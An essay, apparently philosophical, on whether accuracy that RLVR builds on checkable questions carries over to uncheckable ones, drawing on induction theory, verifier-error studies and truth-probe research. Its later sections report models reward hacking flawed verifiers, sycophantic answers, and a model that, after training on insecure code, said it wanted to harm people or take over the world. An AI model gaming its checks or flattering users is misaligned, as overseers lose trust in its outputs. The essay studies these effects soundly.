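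Many real inferences combine the two. Someone who studies the weight of tigers relies on their common biology but also needs to weigh many of them, because their weights vary. The distinction still matters, because random sampling can't support an inference about the glacier question. We could draw 1,000 questions at random from a list of 10,000 uncheckable ones and put them to the model, but we couldn't mark the answers. Drawing benchmark questions at random doesn't help either, since the glacier question wasn't among the questions we could have drawn.

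Claims that are merely expensive to check are a partial exception. A foundation might pay experts to check 50 long proofs chosen at random from a large collection, and the result would support an estimate for the rest. No amount of money would let anyone check a sample of answers about the state of a glacier in 2060 or the feelings of an octopus. For such questions, the accuracy measured on marked answers can carry over to unmarked ones only if both belong to the same kind, meaning that some common cause makes them right.

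### Local facts

The inferences about copper and jade, like those about green and grue, have the same form but differ in strength. John Norton concludes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that inductions are justified by facts, each only in its own domain, rather than by any universal rule. The inference about copper is good because samples of a pure metal generally have the same physical properties under the same conditions. It would be worthless if chemical properties were unstable.

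Norton's facts can be quite specific. "Samples of the same element have the same properties" is too broad, because diamond and graphite are both carbon, but their atoms are arranged differently, so graphite conducts electricity well and diamond hardly conducts. Likewise, the fact that training has improved a model's answers is too broad to support a conclusion about a particular answer on glaciers. For that, we need a fact about how this model produces answers of that sort.

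Critics object that we learn such facts by induction too, so every induction needs a fact and every fact needs an earlier induction, seemingly without end. Norton replies that inductions in different areas support one another and none has to come first. That is plausible for copper, since independent evidence from chemistry, crystallography and electrical engineering supports the same account of the metal. More marked answers would not provide this kind of independent support for an account of a model.

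### The extrapolator's circle

Knowledge of a mechanism supports a projection only if the mechanism also operates in the new cases. It may seem that we can learn this only by examining those cases, but if we could examine them, we would not need to project. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about applying results from one population to another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the problem and quotes the book at length.

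One way to avoid the circle is to assume that two populations are similar unless we know of a relevant difference. Steel calls this simple induction and finds it inadequate. As Trott explains, it makes projection easiest when we know least about a population, because we are then unlikely to know how it differs. Under this rule, someone who knew nothing about how developers train models could apply the measured 95% to the glacier question, but could no longer do so once she learned that only checkable questions could earn a verifiable reward.

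Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on stored food. Researchers knew that aflatoxin caused liver cancer in rats but had not found this effect in mice. People who had eaten it also had high rates of liver cancer, but many were infected with hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Feeding aflatoxin to people in an experiment would have been unethical, so researchers had to work out whether humans were more like rats or mice.

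They compared how the three species process the poison. The initial stage of metabolism was similar in all of them, and even ran faster in mice. At the next stage, mice detoxified the products very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In living rats, what remained of the poison attached itself to DNA and led to a characteristic mutation, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats were the better guide to humans. Nobody had to follow the whole process from food to tumour in a person. (Trott notes that a sceptic could ask for rat cells in a dish as well, in case the differences came from comparing isolated cells with living animals.)

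Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a partial comparison can be enough. Suppose a mechanism has this form:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Here C is exposure to the poison and Y is cancer. If C can influence Y only through stage E, researchers can look for C's effects at E. If they appear, no difference between the species at an earlier stage has blocked the process. Researchers still need to know that E leads to Y in both species and that no route from C to Y bypasses E.

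Khosrowi doubts that this method helps with most predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining an effect they could observe. Policy-makers usually want to predict an effect that has not yet occurred. His example is free insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which reduced malaria in one place. They will work elsewhere only if people hang them over their beds, and some may use them for fishing instead. Before the nets arrive, nobody in the new place has one, so existing statistics cannot show how people there would use them.

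The glacier question is a prediction in Khosrowi's sense, since nobody has observed whether the model's answer is correct. But unlike in the mosquito net case, we can put the question to the model today and record its working, its answer and the activity inside the network. Steel's method could help if we found a stage in this process that made a correct answer probable for both marked and unmarked questions. The difficulty is showing that the stage does this for questions about glaciers as well as algebra.

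Khosrowi also suggests testing parts of a mechanism separately. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask local people what they would do with a net. Similarly, someone could check whether the model gives the glacier's present thickness correctly and correctly calculates how long the glacier would last at a given rate of melting. Passing both checks would make a good forecast more likely, but it would not show that the forecast used a realistic rate for the next thirty years.

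### Four conditions for a causal basis

A causal basis is a causal fact that makes a property recur across a class and so explains why people can project it within that class. To justify carrying a property from old cases to new ones, it has to meet four conditions:

1. The old and new cases share the cause.
2. The cause produces the property we want to project, and not only something that accompanied it in the old cases.
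3. The effect lasts into the new cases, so nothing there switches the cause off or overrides it.
4. We can know that the cause operates in the new cases without first checking whether they have the property.

The failed inference about jade shows why the cause must be shared. The composition and crystal structure of jadeite give it a density of 3.3, but nephrite has a different composition and structure. The collector could have discovered this with a chemical test, without measuring the density of the stone from New Zealand.

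Jade also shows why the cause has to produce the property in question. Jadeite and nephrite both usually occur as masses of interlocking crystals or fibres, which make the stone hard to break. That structure is a causal basis for projecting toughness from jadeite to nephrite, but it doesn't determine their density. So whether a category supports projection depends on the property. Khalidi agrees, noting that we can infer that an emerald is green, but not that it is oval.

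Slater's thermostat shows why the effect must last. The guest room may have the same thermostat in January as in October, but a power cut would make October's temperature a poor guide to January's. The last condition is needed to avoid the extrapolator's circle. Copper meets this condition because a chemist can identify the metal from the X-rays it gives off when irradiated, without passing a current through it.

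A species can meet the conditions for projecting one property but not another. In mallard embryos, as in those of other ducks, the tissue between the toes survives, whereas in chicks most of it dies. Mallards inherit this pattern of development from common ancestors, so both sexes have webbed feet all year round. A biologist who identifies a mallard from the DNA in a feather can therefore predict its webbed feet without seeing them. Nobody can predict a green head as safely, because head colour varies with sex and season. Female mallards have most of the same genes as males, but hormones from the ovary give them brown heads. Males have green heads for most of the year but lose the colour when they moult in summer. Someone who studied only males in April would see only green heads and might correctly believe that mallards share their ancestry, but would be wrong to predict green heads for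 most mallards in July.

| Projection | Shared cause | Produces the property | Effect lasts | Known without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity across pure copper | Yes | Yes | Yes, at similar temperatures | Yes |
| Density from jadeite to nephrite | No | Only in jadeite | No | A chemical test shows that it fails |
| Toughness across massive jade | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the stone has cracks | Yes |
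| Webbed feet across mallards | Yes | Yes | Yes, barring injury or rare defects | Yes |
| Green heads from males in April to all mallards | Inherited genes are shared | Not in most females | Not in males in summer | Knowledge of sex and season shows that it fails |

Most of these conditions are matters of degree. A few hundredths of a percent of phosphorus, which manufacturers add to copper for water pipes, can lower its conductivity by 15% or more. The cause is still present and the pipe still conducts, but the figure for pure copper is no longer right. Khosrowi describes the same problem in a formula for the effect of one population's policy in another:

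change in outcome per unit of treatment = β + γW

Suppose the treatment is a reduction in class size, the outcome is a test score and W measures teacher quality. With invented values of β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the gain is 3 points in a district where W is 4. In a district where W is 2, the formula predicts 2 points. But if teacher quality matters less there and γ is only 0.1, the true gain is 1.2 points. Someone who knew only that the policy works in both districts could predict an improvement but not its size. Likewise, a cause that makes a model accurate about both algebra and glaciers could justify trusting its glacier answers more than a guess, but we still wouldn't know whether they are right 95% of the time or 65%.

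## Whether rewarding correct answers selects for accuracy

Someone who takes training to be the causal basis of a model's accuracy can argue as follows:

1. The same network produces the model's answers to checkable and uncheckable questions.
2. Training rewarded that network for correct answers.
3. Rewarding a network for correct answers gives it a disposition to answer correctly.
4. So the model's measured accuracy carries over to questions that nobody can check.

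This argument has considerable merit. A model that does well on a new examination can't have memorised the answers, and a general ability to work things out would explain its success well. People also reason this way about one another. A patient trusts a doctor's opinion on an unusual case partly because the medical school passed only students who had answered its questions correctly. But the patient also has long experience of how people apply what they have learned to new situations. Nobody has comparable experience of language models on questions whose answers can't be checked, so the argument has to rely on what its premises establish about training.

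### One network can contain several mechanisms

The answers about algebra and the answers about glaciers need to share whatever makes the algebra answers correct. That may be only a part of the network, so the answers may not share it even though one network writes both.

Imagine a very simple network with two parts. One part gives a possible answer a score *a* by working the problem out. The other gives it a score *b* according to how believable it sounds. A switch *s*, with a value between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

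score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose *s* is 0.99 on competition problems and 0.01 on questions about the future. On a competition problem, a small change in *a* alters the score 99 times as much as an equal change in *b*. RLVR adjusts each part according to its influence on the result, so nearly all of the improvement goes to the part that works problems out. When someone asks about the glacier, the other part gets 99% of the weight, and the rewards have hardly changed that part.

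Real networks do not divide so neatly, although some large models do contain switches. In a "mixture of experts", a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the rest don't process it. Engineers adopted this design to save computing, and the sub-networks rarely correspond to subjects such as algebra or climate science. The design shows only that a model doesn't always use the same parts.

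Two answers can also share only some of their causes. RLVR on competition problems may well have improved the arithmetic in a glacier forecast, but those problems don't require judgements about future snowfall and emissions.

### What the verifier accepts

RLVR rewards a reply when the verifier accepts it, but the verifier can be wrong. It can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of these errors.

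When programs that compare final answers by fixed rules make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers, sometimes because a model wrote "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". On general-science questions, they reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They occasionally accept wrong answers too. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

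Other kinds of check often accept wrong answers. A program can pass every test written for it and still fail on an input nobody thought of. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, using the public tests that accompany programming problems and, for logic puzzles, a program that looks only for broken rules of format and content. A language model acting as judge can reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones, and some judges approve a reply consisting of a single colon.

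| Check and task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model as judge, same task | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Public tests, programming (CodeContests) | 0% | 8.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Public tests, programming (TACO) | 0% | 12.1% | Xu and colleagues |
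| Partial rule checks, logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 0% | 65.2% | Xu and colleagues |

Even if tests pass few of the wrong answers, most rewards can go to wrong answers when correct ones are rare. For one small model on TACO, the measurements of Xu and colleagues imply that about 62 of every 1,000 programs were correct. The tests passed all 62 and about 113 of the 938 wrong ones, so roughly 65% of the rewards went to wrong programs. Training on these rewards still slightly raised the share of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts, from 13.6% to 15.9%. The share rose to 19.5% when the researchers instead trained the model only to avoid programs that had failed, since all of those were wrong.

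Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, explain why a poor verifier can still be useful. Let ρ₀ be the rate of false passes and ρ₁ the rate of false failures, and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

average reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × c

At the table's rates for the language-model judge, a wrong answer earns 0.336 on average and a correct one earns 0.838. The difference is about half of what a perfect verifier would give, but it still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A seven-billion-parameter model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. A different model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions.

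The formula assumes that errors do not depend on what a reply contains, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often do. When a verifier's errors depend on wording, a model can learn the wording that triggers them. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly accepted replies containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under accurate rewards. When a model was trained with a judge that certain stock openings could fool, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another model began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

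Verifiers may also become less reliable as models improve. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

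How much these errors weaken the argument therefore depends on the verifier. The claim that "training rewarded correct answers" is close to true for competition mathematics graded by a careful rule-based checker, but it would be badly misleading for a model that had learned to exploit a judge that often accepts wrong answers.

### Selection for and selection of

In 1984 Sober distinguished two senses of "selection". A process selects for a property if having that property causes success, and there is selection of whatever else the successful things have in common. He illustrated this with his young son's toy, in a passage that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and discs set one above another. The holes in the discs get smaller from top to bottom, so when the child shakes the toy, the smallest balls end up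 at the bottom.

*From Toys to Games* points out that the balls also have different colours. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy collects green balls at the bottom. This is selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because a ball's width determines whether it falls through a hole, and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

In RLVR, passing the verifier is like falling through a hole. A model's average reward over a whole course of training is

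average reward = Σ w(x) × P(the answer to x passes)

where the sum covers the training questions and w(x) is the share of the training spent on question x. Suppose that a generally accurate model and one with only check-limited accuracy both have a 95% chance of passing on every training question. Every term in the sum is then the same for both, and each earns 0.95. The glacier question has no term, so their rewards would be equal however much their accuracy about glaciers differed.

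This doesn't mean that RLVR selects for passing the verifier instead of accuracy. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, identify a similar mistake in arguments about evolution. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a hind leg. The signal is quiet, which might protect them from predators, and other frogs can notice it in a noisy place. Biologists can ask which of these effects explains why the behaviour evolved. It is probably the second, since the behaviour evolved several times in species that live beside fast, noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured a signal that works in noise or one that increases fitness, because working in noise is how the signal increases fitness.

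Calculating correctly is only one way to pass a verifier, so a pass can have competing explanations. On one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi discuss, models had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the verifier checked only the labels they predicted. A model could therefore pass either by finding the rule or by listing the labels without it. After RLVR, some models listed the labels, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

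Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) selects for accuracy on the kinds of question it rewards, not for accuracy in general. When a model gets an algebra problem right, it is rewarded for being right about algebra. No model has been rewarded for being right about glaciers. Accuracy about glaciers may have developed alongside accuracy in algebra, but the rewards did not select for it. The premise that rewarding correct answers produces a disposition to be correct is therefore true only of the kinds of question that earned rewards. For other kinds, training has not met the condition that the cause must produce the property itself.

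Rewarding correct algebra answers would also make a model more accurate about glaciers if the changes that improve its algebra answers also improve its glacier answers. The toy is a poor guide to whether they do, because shaking it sorts the balls without altering them, whereas RLVR repeatedly alters one network. How those changes affect other subjects depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit its training equally well. Biologists learned what the frogs' signal was for by comparing species from different habitats, and researchers can likewise train models on different questions and compare the results.

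### Where mistakes had a cost

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the human mind. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) argued that every reasonable expectation depends on a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection presumably produced this sense. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) explains how this argument answers Goodman's riddle. People see green things, but not grue things, as alike because recognising green things helped their ancestors survive and have children. Past selection thus gives people a reason to rely on their sense of similarity in new cases, much as training might give them a reason to rely on a model.

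Critics reply that natural selection gives us reason to trust our inborn sense of similarity only where mistakes were harmful. Someone who could not tell poisonous berries from good ones was likely to die young, but false beliefs about the inside of the sun did no harm. Quine himself saw this inborn sense as a starting point and expected the sciences to replace it with standards drawn from their own theories.

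Wilkins and Griffiths call a link between truth and evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 that, according to tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true. They find such a bridge for everyday beliefs about nearby objects. An animal that acts as if there is a river ahead gets to drink if there is one and wastes energy if there isn't, so the truth of the belief helps explain the animal's success. They find no such bridge for religious beliefs, because none of the leading accounts of how those beliefs evolved refers to whether they are true. There is also no direct bridge for calculus or claims about quantum particles, since being right about them didn't help early humans survive.

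People still trust calculus, and Wilkins and Griffiths explain this trust through an indirect link to evolution. Scientists can examine a new method with the ordinary faculties that evolution made reliable, and adopt it if it passes. Vlerick and Broadbent (2015), in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, are less willing to extend trust from one domain to another, and recommend assessing each way of forming beliefs separately in each domain.

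RLVR provides a direct bridge for competition problems, because being right about them affects the reward, but not for the question about the glacier. An indirect bridge is possible if the model sets out its reasons and a glaciologist examines them. But her confidence would then come mainly from the reasons themselves, which she could have examined in the same way if a student had written them. Vlerick and Broadbent also recommend an assessment that nobody can carry out in a domain where the answers can't be checked.

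Even where a bridge exists, selection leaves room for error. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so according to Wilkins and Griffiths, organisms acquire only as much relevant truth as their resources allow. They also have to trade one kind of mistake against another. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be wrong about predators but may still outlive a calmer one. RLVR can also bias a model toward guessing. If a verifier gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model trained this way may give a confident date for the glacier because its training rewarded guessing.

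### Galileo's telescope

In August 1609 Galileo took a group of Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's and showed them distant ships through his telescope. The ships became visible to the naked eye about two hours later, so anyone who doubted the instrument could check it by waiting. The following January he pointed a better telescope at Jupiter and saw small points of light beside it, which he took to be moons, but nobody could go there and check. That April a sceptic in Bologna, Martin Horky, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but gave false images of the sky, where it showed some stars double.

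Horky was wrong about Jupiter's moons. Still, more ships would not have changed his mind, because he already accepted that the telescope worked on ships. An explanation of how it worked did bear on his doubt. In his *Dioptrice* of 1611, Kepler showed how two lenses can form a magnified image. Glass bends the light from Jupiter in the same way as it bends the light from a ship, so the explanation covers both. Kepler didn't know the exact law of refraction, but an approximation that holds for small angles was good enough. (Astronomers were also persuaded by seeing the moons through other telescopes and by the regular periods in which the moons went round.)

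An explanation of this kind can also show where an instrument will fail. In July 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as three bodies, a large one with a smaller one on each side. His telescope was too weak to show the rings, which Christiaan Huygens identified in the 1650s. Tests on ships had not revealed this problem, but someone who understands how sharp an image such a lens can form would expect trouble with an object as small and distant as Saturn.

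A model's benchmark scores are like the tests on the ships. Knowledge of its training mostly resembles knowledge of how Galileo chose his lenses, although it concerns causes, as Kepler's explanation does. Galileo wrote in 1610 that only a few of the more than sixty telescopes he had made were good enough to show everything he had seen in the sky. If a maker keeps only the telescopes that show ships clearly and sells one, the buyer knows why she received that telescope rather than a reject, but she doesn't yet know what its lenses will do to the light from Saturn.

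Training is over before anyone asks about the glacier, so it can influence the answer only through the parameters it left behind. Once those are fixed, its history makes no further difference:

P(correct | parameters, question, training history) = P(correct | parameters, question)

Two models with identical parameters would answer alike even if they had been trained differently. How a model was trained is therefore indirect evidence of how it works now. It may still be some of the best evidence available, because nobody can tell how a model works just by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters, and methods for looking inside networks are still incomplete.

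This affects the two remaining conditions for a causal basis. The effect of training lasts in one sense, since a released model keeps its parameters until its developers change them, but the mechanism that produces its algebra answers may not be the one that produces its answer about the glacier. Developers can look up how they trained the model without checking any of its uncheckable answers, but they can't tell from their records which mechanism produces the glacier answer.

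### Features that predict well and may be artefacts

A mechanism can also succeed on new test cases for reasons that have little to do with their subject. Buckner's examples come from networks that classify pictures. One network recognised a photograph of a panda, but after researchers altered the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, it labelled the animal a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues later trained networks entirely on altered pictures of this kind, and Buckner reports that these networks were good at classifying ordinary pictures they had not seen. The features that people couldn't see therefore helped to predict what was in a picture, and were not meaningless noise from the training pictures, as researchers had first supposed.

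Buckner argues that a feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, something that observation adds to the scene. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but nothing in the scene has its shape. In Germany, he had visual migraines only while cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged pattern in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest and would not have helped him recognise a forest in winter.

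Competition mathematics may offer models a clue of this sort. People who set problems like to choose numbers that lead to a neat result, so a neat result is some evidence that the working is right. A model could learn to revise its working until the result looked neat, and this would improve its score on new competitions as well as old ones. The clue comes from examiners' habits, so it would not help a model predict the year in which a glacier will disappear. Buckner's examples show that networks can rely on features people would never choose, but not how often language models do so. He also warns against dismissing every strange feature as an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that people miss.

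Buckner suggests comparing networks of different designs to tell artefacts from real features, because independent methods are unlikely to share an artefact. But networks may not be independent enough for this to work well. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others, and they tend to give it the same wrong label. Language models have a similar problem as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes. If nine models all predict that a glacier will be gone by 2060, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

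His other suggestion is to test whether changing a feature changes the thing it predicts. Taking a pill for the migraine, for example, would not have affected the trees. Nobody can run that test on the glacier in 2060, but researchers can ask the model to assume one degree of further warming, then four, and see whether the predicted date changes. If it stays the same, the model is probably not basing its answer on anything that affects the ice. If the date moves earlier by a sensible amount, that is some evidence that the answer depends on a relevant mechanism, although the prediction could still be wrong by twenty years.

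## What shapes answers where no check was applied

When a verifier scores every training question, a network that is accurate on all questions earns the same rewards as one that is accurate only on questions that can be checked. Which behaviour a network learns must then depend on something else, such as how easy each is to learn or what the network already learned from predicting text. Many developers also reward answers that nobody has checked, and those rewards can favour either behaviour.

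### One method or many

Suppose we train a network to add two whole numbers below 100 and show it 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. It could store 3,000 separate answers, or it could learn to add digit by digit and carry. Both solutions get every training pair right, but only carrying also works on the other 7,000. Which solution the network reaches depends on its inductive bias. The network's design, its starting parameters and the way training adjusts them all shape this bias. RLVR starts from a model that can already predict text, so what the model learned from predicting text shapes it too. The prior odds between plain and check-limited accuracy depend largely on inductive bias.

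There is reason to expect training to favor general methods, because they help with more questions. If a training set has 20 subjects with 250 questions each, a habit of testing each step against the previous one can help with all 5,000 questions, so all 5,000 can strengthen it. At most 250 can strengthen a trick that works only in geometry. If general habits like this produced most of the model's correct answers, they would probably improve its answers about glaciers too. That would be the kind of fact about training that Sober asks for instead of an appeal to simplicity.

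But networks don't always find the general method. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", even though a short general procedure exists.

A more serious difficulty is that answering accurately is not the only general method a model could learn. It could instead learn to give whatever answer a competent marker would accept. That is the correct answer when the marker has an answer key, but the one that sounds right when nobody can check. The same rule covers both algebra and glaciers. A bias towards general methods therefore makes it less likely that a model learned twenty separate tricks, but we can't tell from it whether the model learned to give correct answers or acceptable ones.

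### Looking for a general signal of truth

Researchers can also look inside a network for a general method. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each. To build a truth probe, researchers record these numbers for statements they know to be true or false, subtract the average, and fit a weight to each number so that

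P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If one direction separates true from false statements about both cities and sums, the network may represent truth the same way for both.

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

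*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported an influential and encouraging early result. In Meta's LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted to one set of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", also worked on other sets. The signal seemed more general in the larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction.

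A probe might detect only likely wording, because true sentences are often the ones people write. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this with negated sentences, among which the likelier ones tended to be false. For example, "France" is the most probable next word after "Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. They also gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Swaps in certain places pushed the model's answer towards "true", which shows that the model used the information stored there.

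These experiments concern statements that a model reads. The glacier question also requires knowing whether the network contains a signal about its own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) searched for such a signal in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. For one model on a set of trivia questions, a probe scored 0.85 at those words, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply. But a probe fitted to one task worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several distinct signals of truth.

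Later work on models' own answers mostly agrees. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, fitted probes to seven sets of questions. Probes for general knowledge worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not work well outside their own subjects, and most pairs of probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly unrelated directions for different types of task, and reports that about fifty marked answers are enough to fit a good probe. That makes probing easy for a new subject with an answer key, but doesn't help with a subject that has none.

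The evidence is more mixed for statements that a model reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied how many steps a model needs to tell whether a statement is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical truths and truths within fiction. Their probes worked well when trained on one kind and tested on another, but did badly on sycophantic answers, in which a model drops its original answer for one preferred by a user who claims to be an expert. In the table, the results on sums and cities come from Poulis and colleagues, and those on sycophantic answers come from Ying and colleagues.

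| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Statements about where cities are, when the prompt asks if they are correct | 1.00 |
| Plain statements about cities | The same kind of statement with "not", in early layers | about 0 |
| Counts over a list of two cities | Counts over a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Four kinds of ordinary truth | Sycophantic answers, model trained only to predict text | 0.74 |
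| Four kinds of ordinary truth | Sycophantic answers, same model after further training | 0.62 |

The perfect score of the sums probe on cities is striking because the two subjects have little in common. But a probe fitted to short lists of cities did little better than guessing on longer ones. A probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model contained a usable signal that the short-list probe missed. Forecasting a glacier takes many more steps than counting five cities, so a probe fitted to short questions may fail there too.

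The results on sycophancy are directly relevant to accuracy on questions nobody can check, since a sycophantic answer replaces what the model would otherwise have said with something that pleases someone. Training after text prediction moved the signal for such answers further from the signals for ordinary truth. Poulis and colleagues used models with at most nine billion parameters, and the main model Ying and colleagues used had 70 billion. If the signal becomes more general as models get larger, as Marks and Tegmark thought, the largest commercial models may do better.

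Ying and colleagues nevertheless believe that a general truth direction exists, because a single probe fitted to all their kinds of statement at once, including the sycophantic ones, did well on all of them. This is compatible with Azizian and colleagues' finding that probes fitted to every task except one did much worse on the one left out. A general direction may exist even though nobody can find it without labelled examples from the subject of interest, and no such examples are available for questions about 2060.

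### Reading the signal on an unchecked answer

A reliable truth probe would let researchers avoid the extrapolator's circle, because they could read its signal without knowing whether the glacier will survive. They could fit the probe to ten subjects, test it on ten others, and then apply it to the model's answer about the glacier. Success on all ten test subjects would be evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the subject. But the test subjects would have to differ from the first ten as much as glacier forecasts do, including in the number of steps they require.

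Researchers would also have to show that the signal affects what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing the activations along different directions. Pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general signal may therefore reflect whether a statement is true without controlling what the model writes. The swap between Chicago and Toronto did change a verdict, but it replaced all the activations at one point in the network and involved only a simple fact.

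Even a signal that works across all subjects might not track truth about the future. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how training on text prediction alone could produce such a signal. In much writing, true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a network can predict the next sentence better if it registers which sort of text it is reading. The paper's small one-layer network learned individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false. This mechanism is a reason to think the signal could cover climate science as well as algebra, since the prediction task is the same for both. But mistakes that careful writers share would also appear among true statements, so a signal learned this way could mark them as true.

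A probe on the glacier answer might therefore show whether the answer agrees with the network's own best estimate, but not whether that estimate is any good. That would still be useful. Orgad and colleagues found that they could sometimes identify the correct answer from a model's activations even though the model kept giving a wrong one. If a model has only check-limited accuracy because it replaces a better answer with a more pleasing one, a probe might detect the replacement, but it would not help if the network never formed a better answer.

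### A character whose traits come together

Text prediction also teaches a network to imitate people, because it has to continue speeches, quarrels and exam answers by all sorts of writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that later training picks out one of the characters the network has learned to imitate and refines it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, call this character the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that reply to that request. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that person in general, including in ways unrelated to the example.

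RLVR could favour accuracy even on questions where no check was applied. Someone who sets out the steps of a proof, notices a slip and corrects it is more likely to be a conscientious person than a bluffer, and a conscientious person will probably also take care over a question about glaciers. By rewarding careful algebra, RLVR would then strengthen a character who is careful about everything. The two subjects would be linked because of how traits go together in the people whose writing the network learned to predict.

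The main evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. The model also began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although this training involved only code. Training on the same replies did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training acts on character, since inserting a flaw suggests malice when done in secret but obedience when the user asked for it.

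In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then gave 38 as the number of US states. That was correct between 1876 and 1889, so the model had apparently taken on the character of someone from the nineteenth century. Here, training on one subject made answers about another less accurate.

The effects can reach text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The model would solve a probability problem if the coin landed heads and help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's words, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the version trained only on text prediction typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance. Later training had apparently given the Assistant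 preferences that also influenced what the model wrote for the user.

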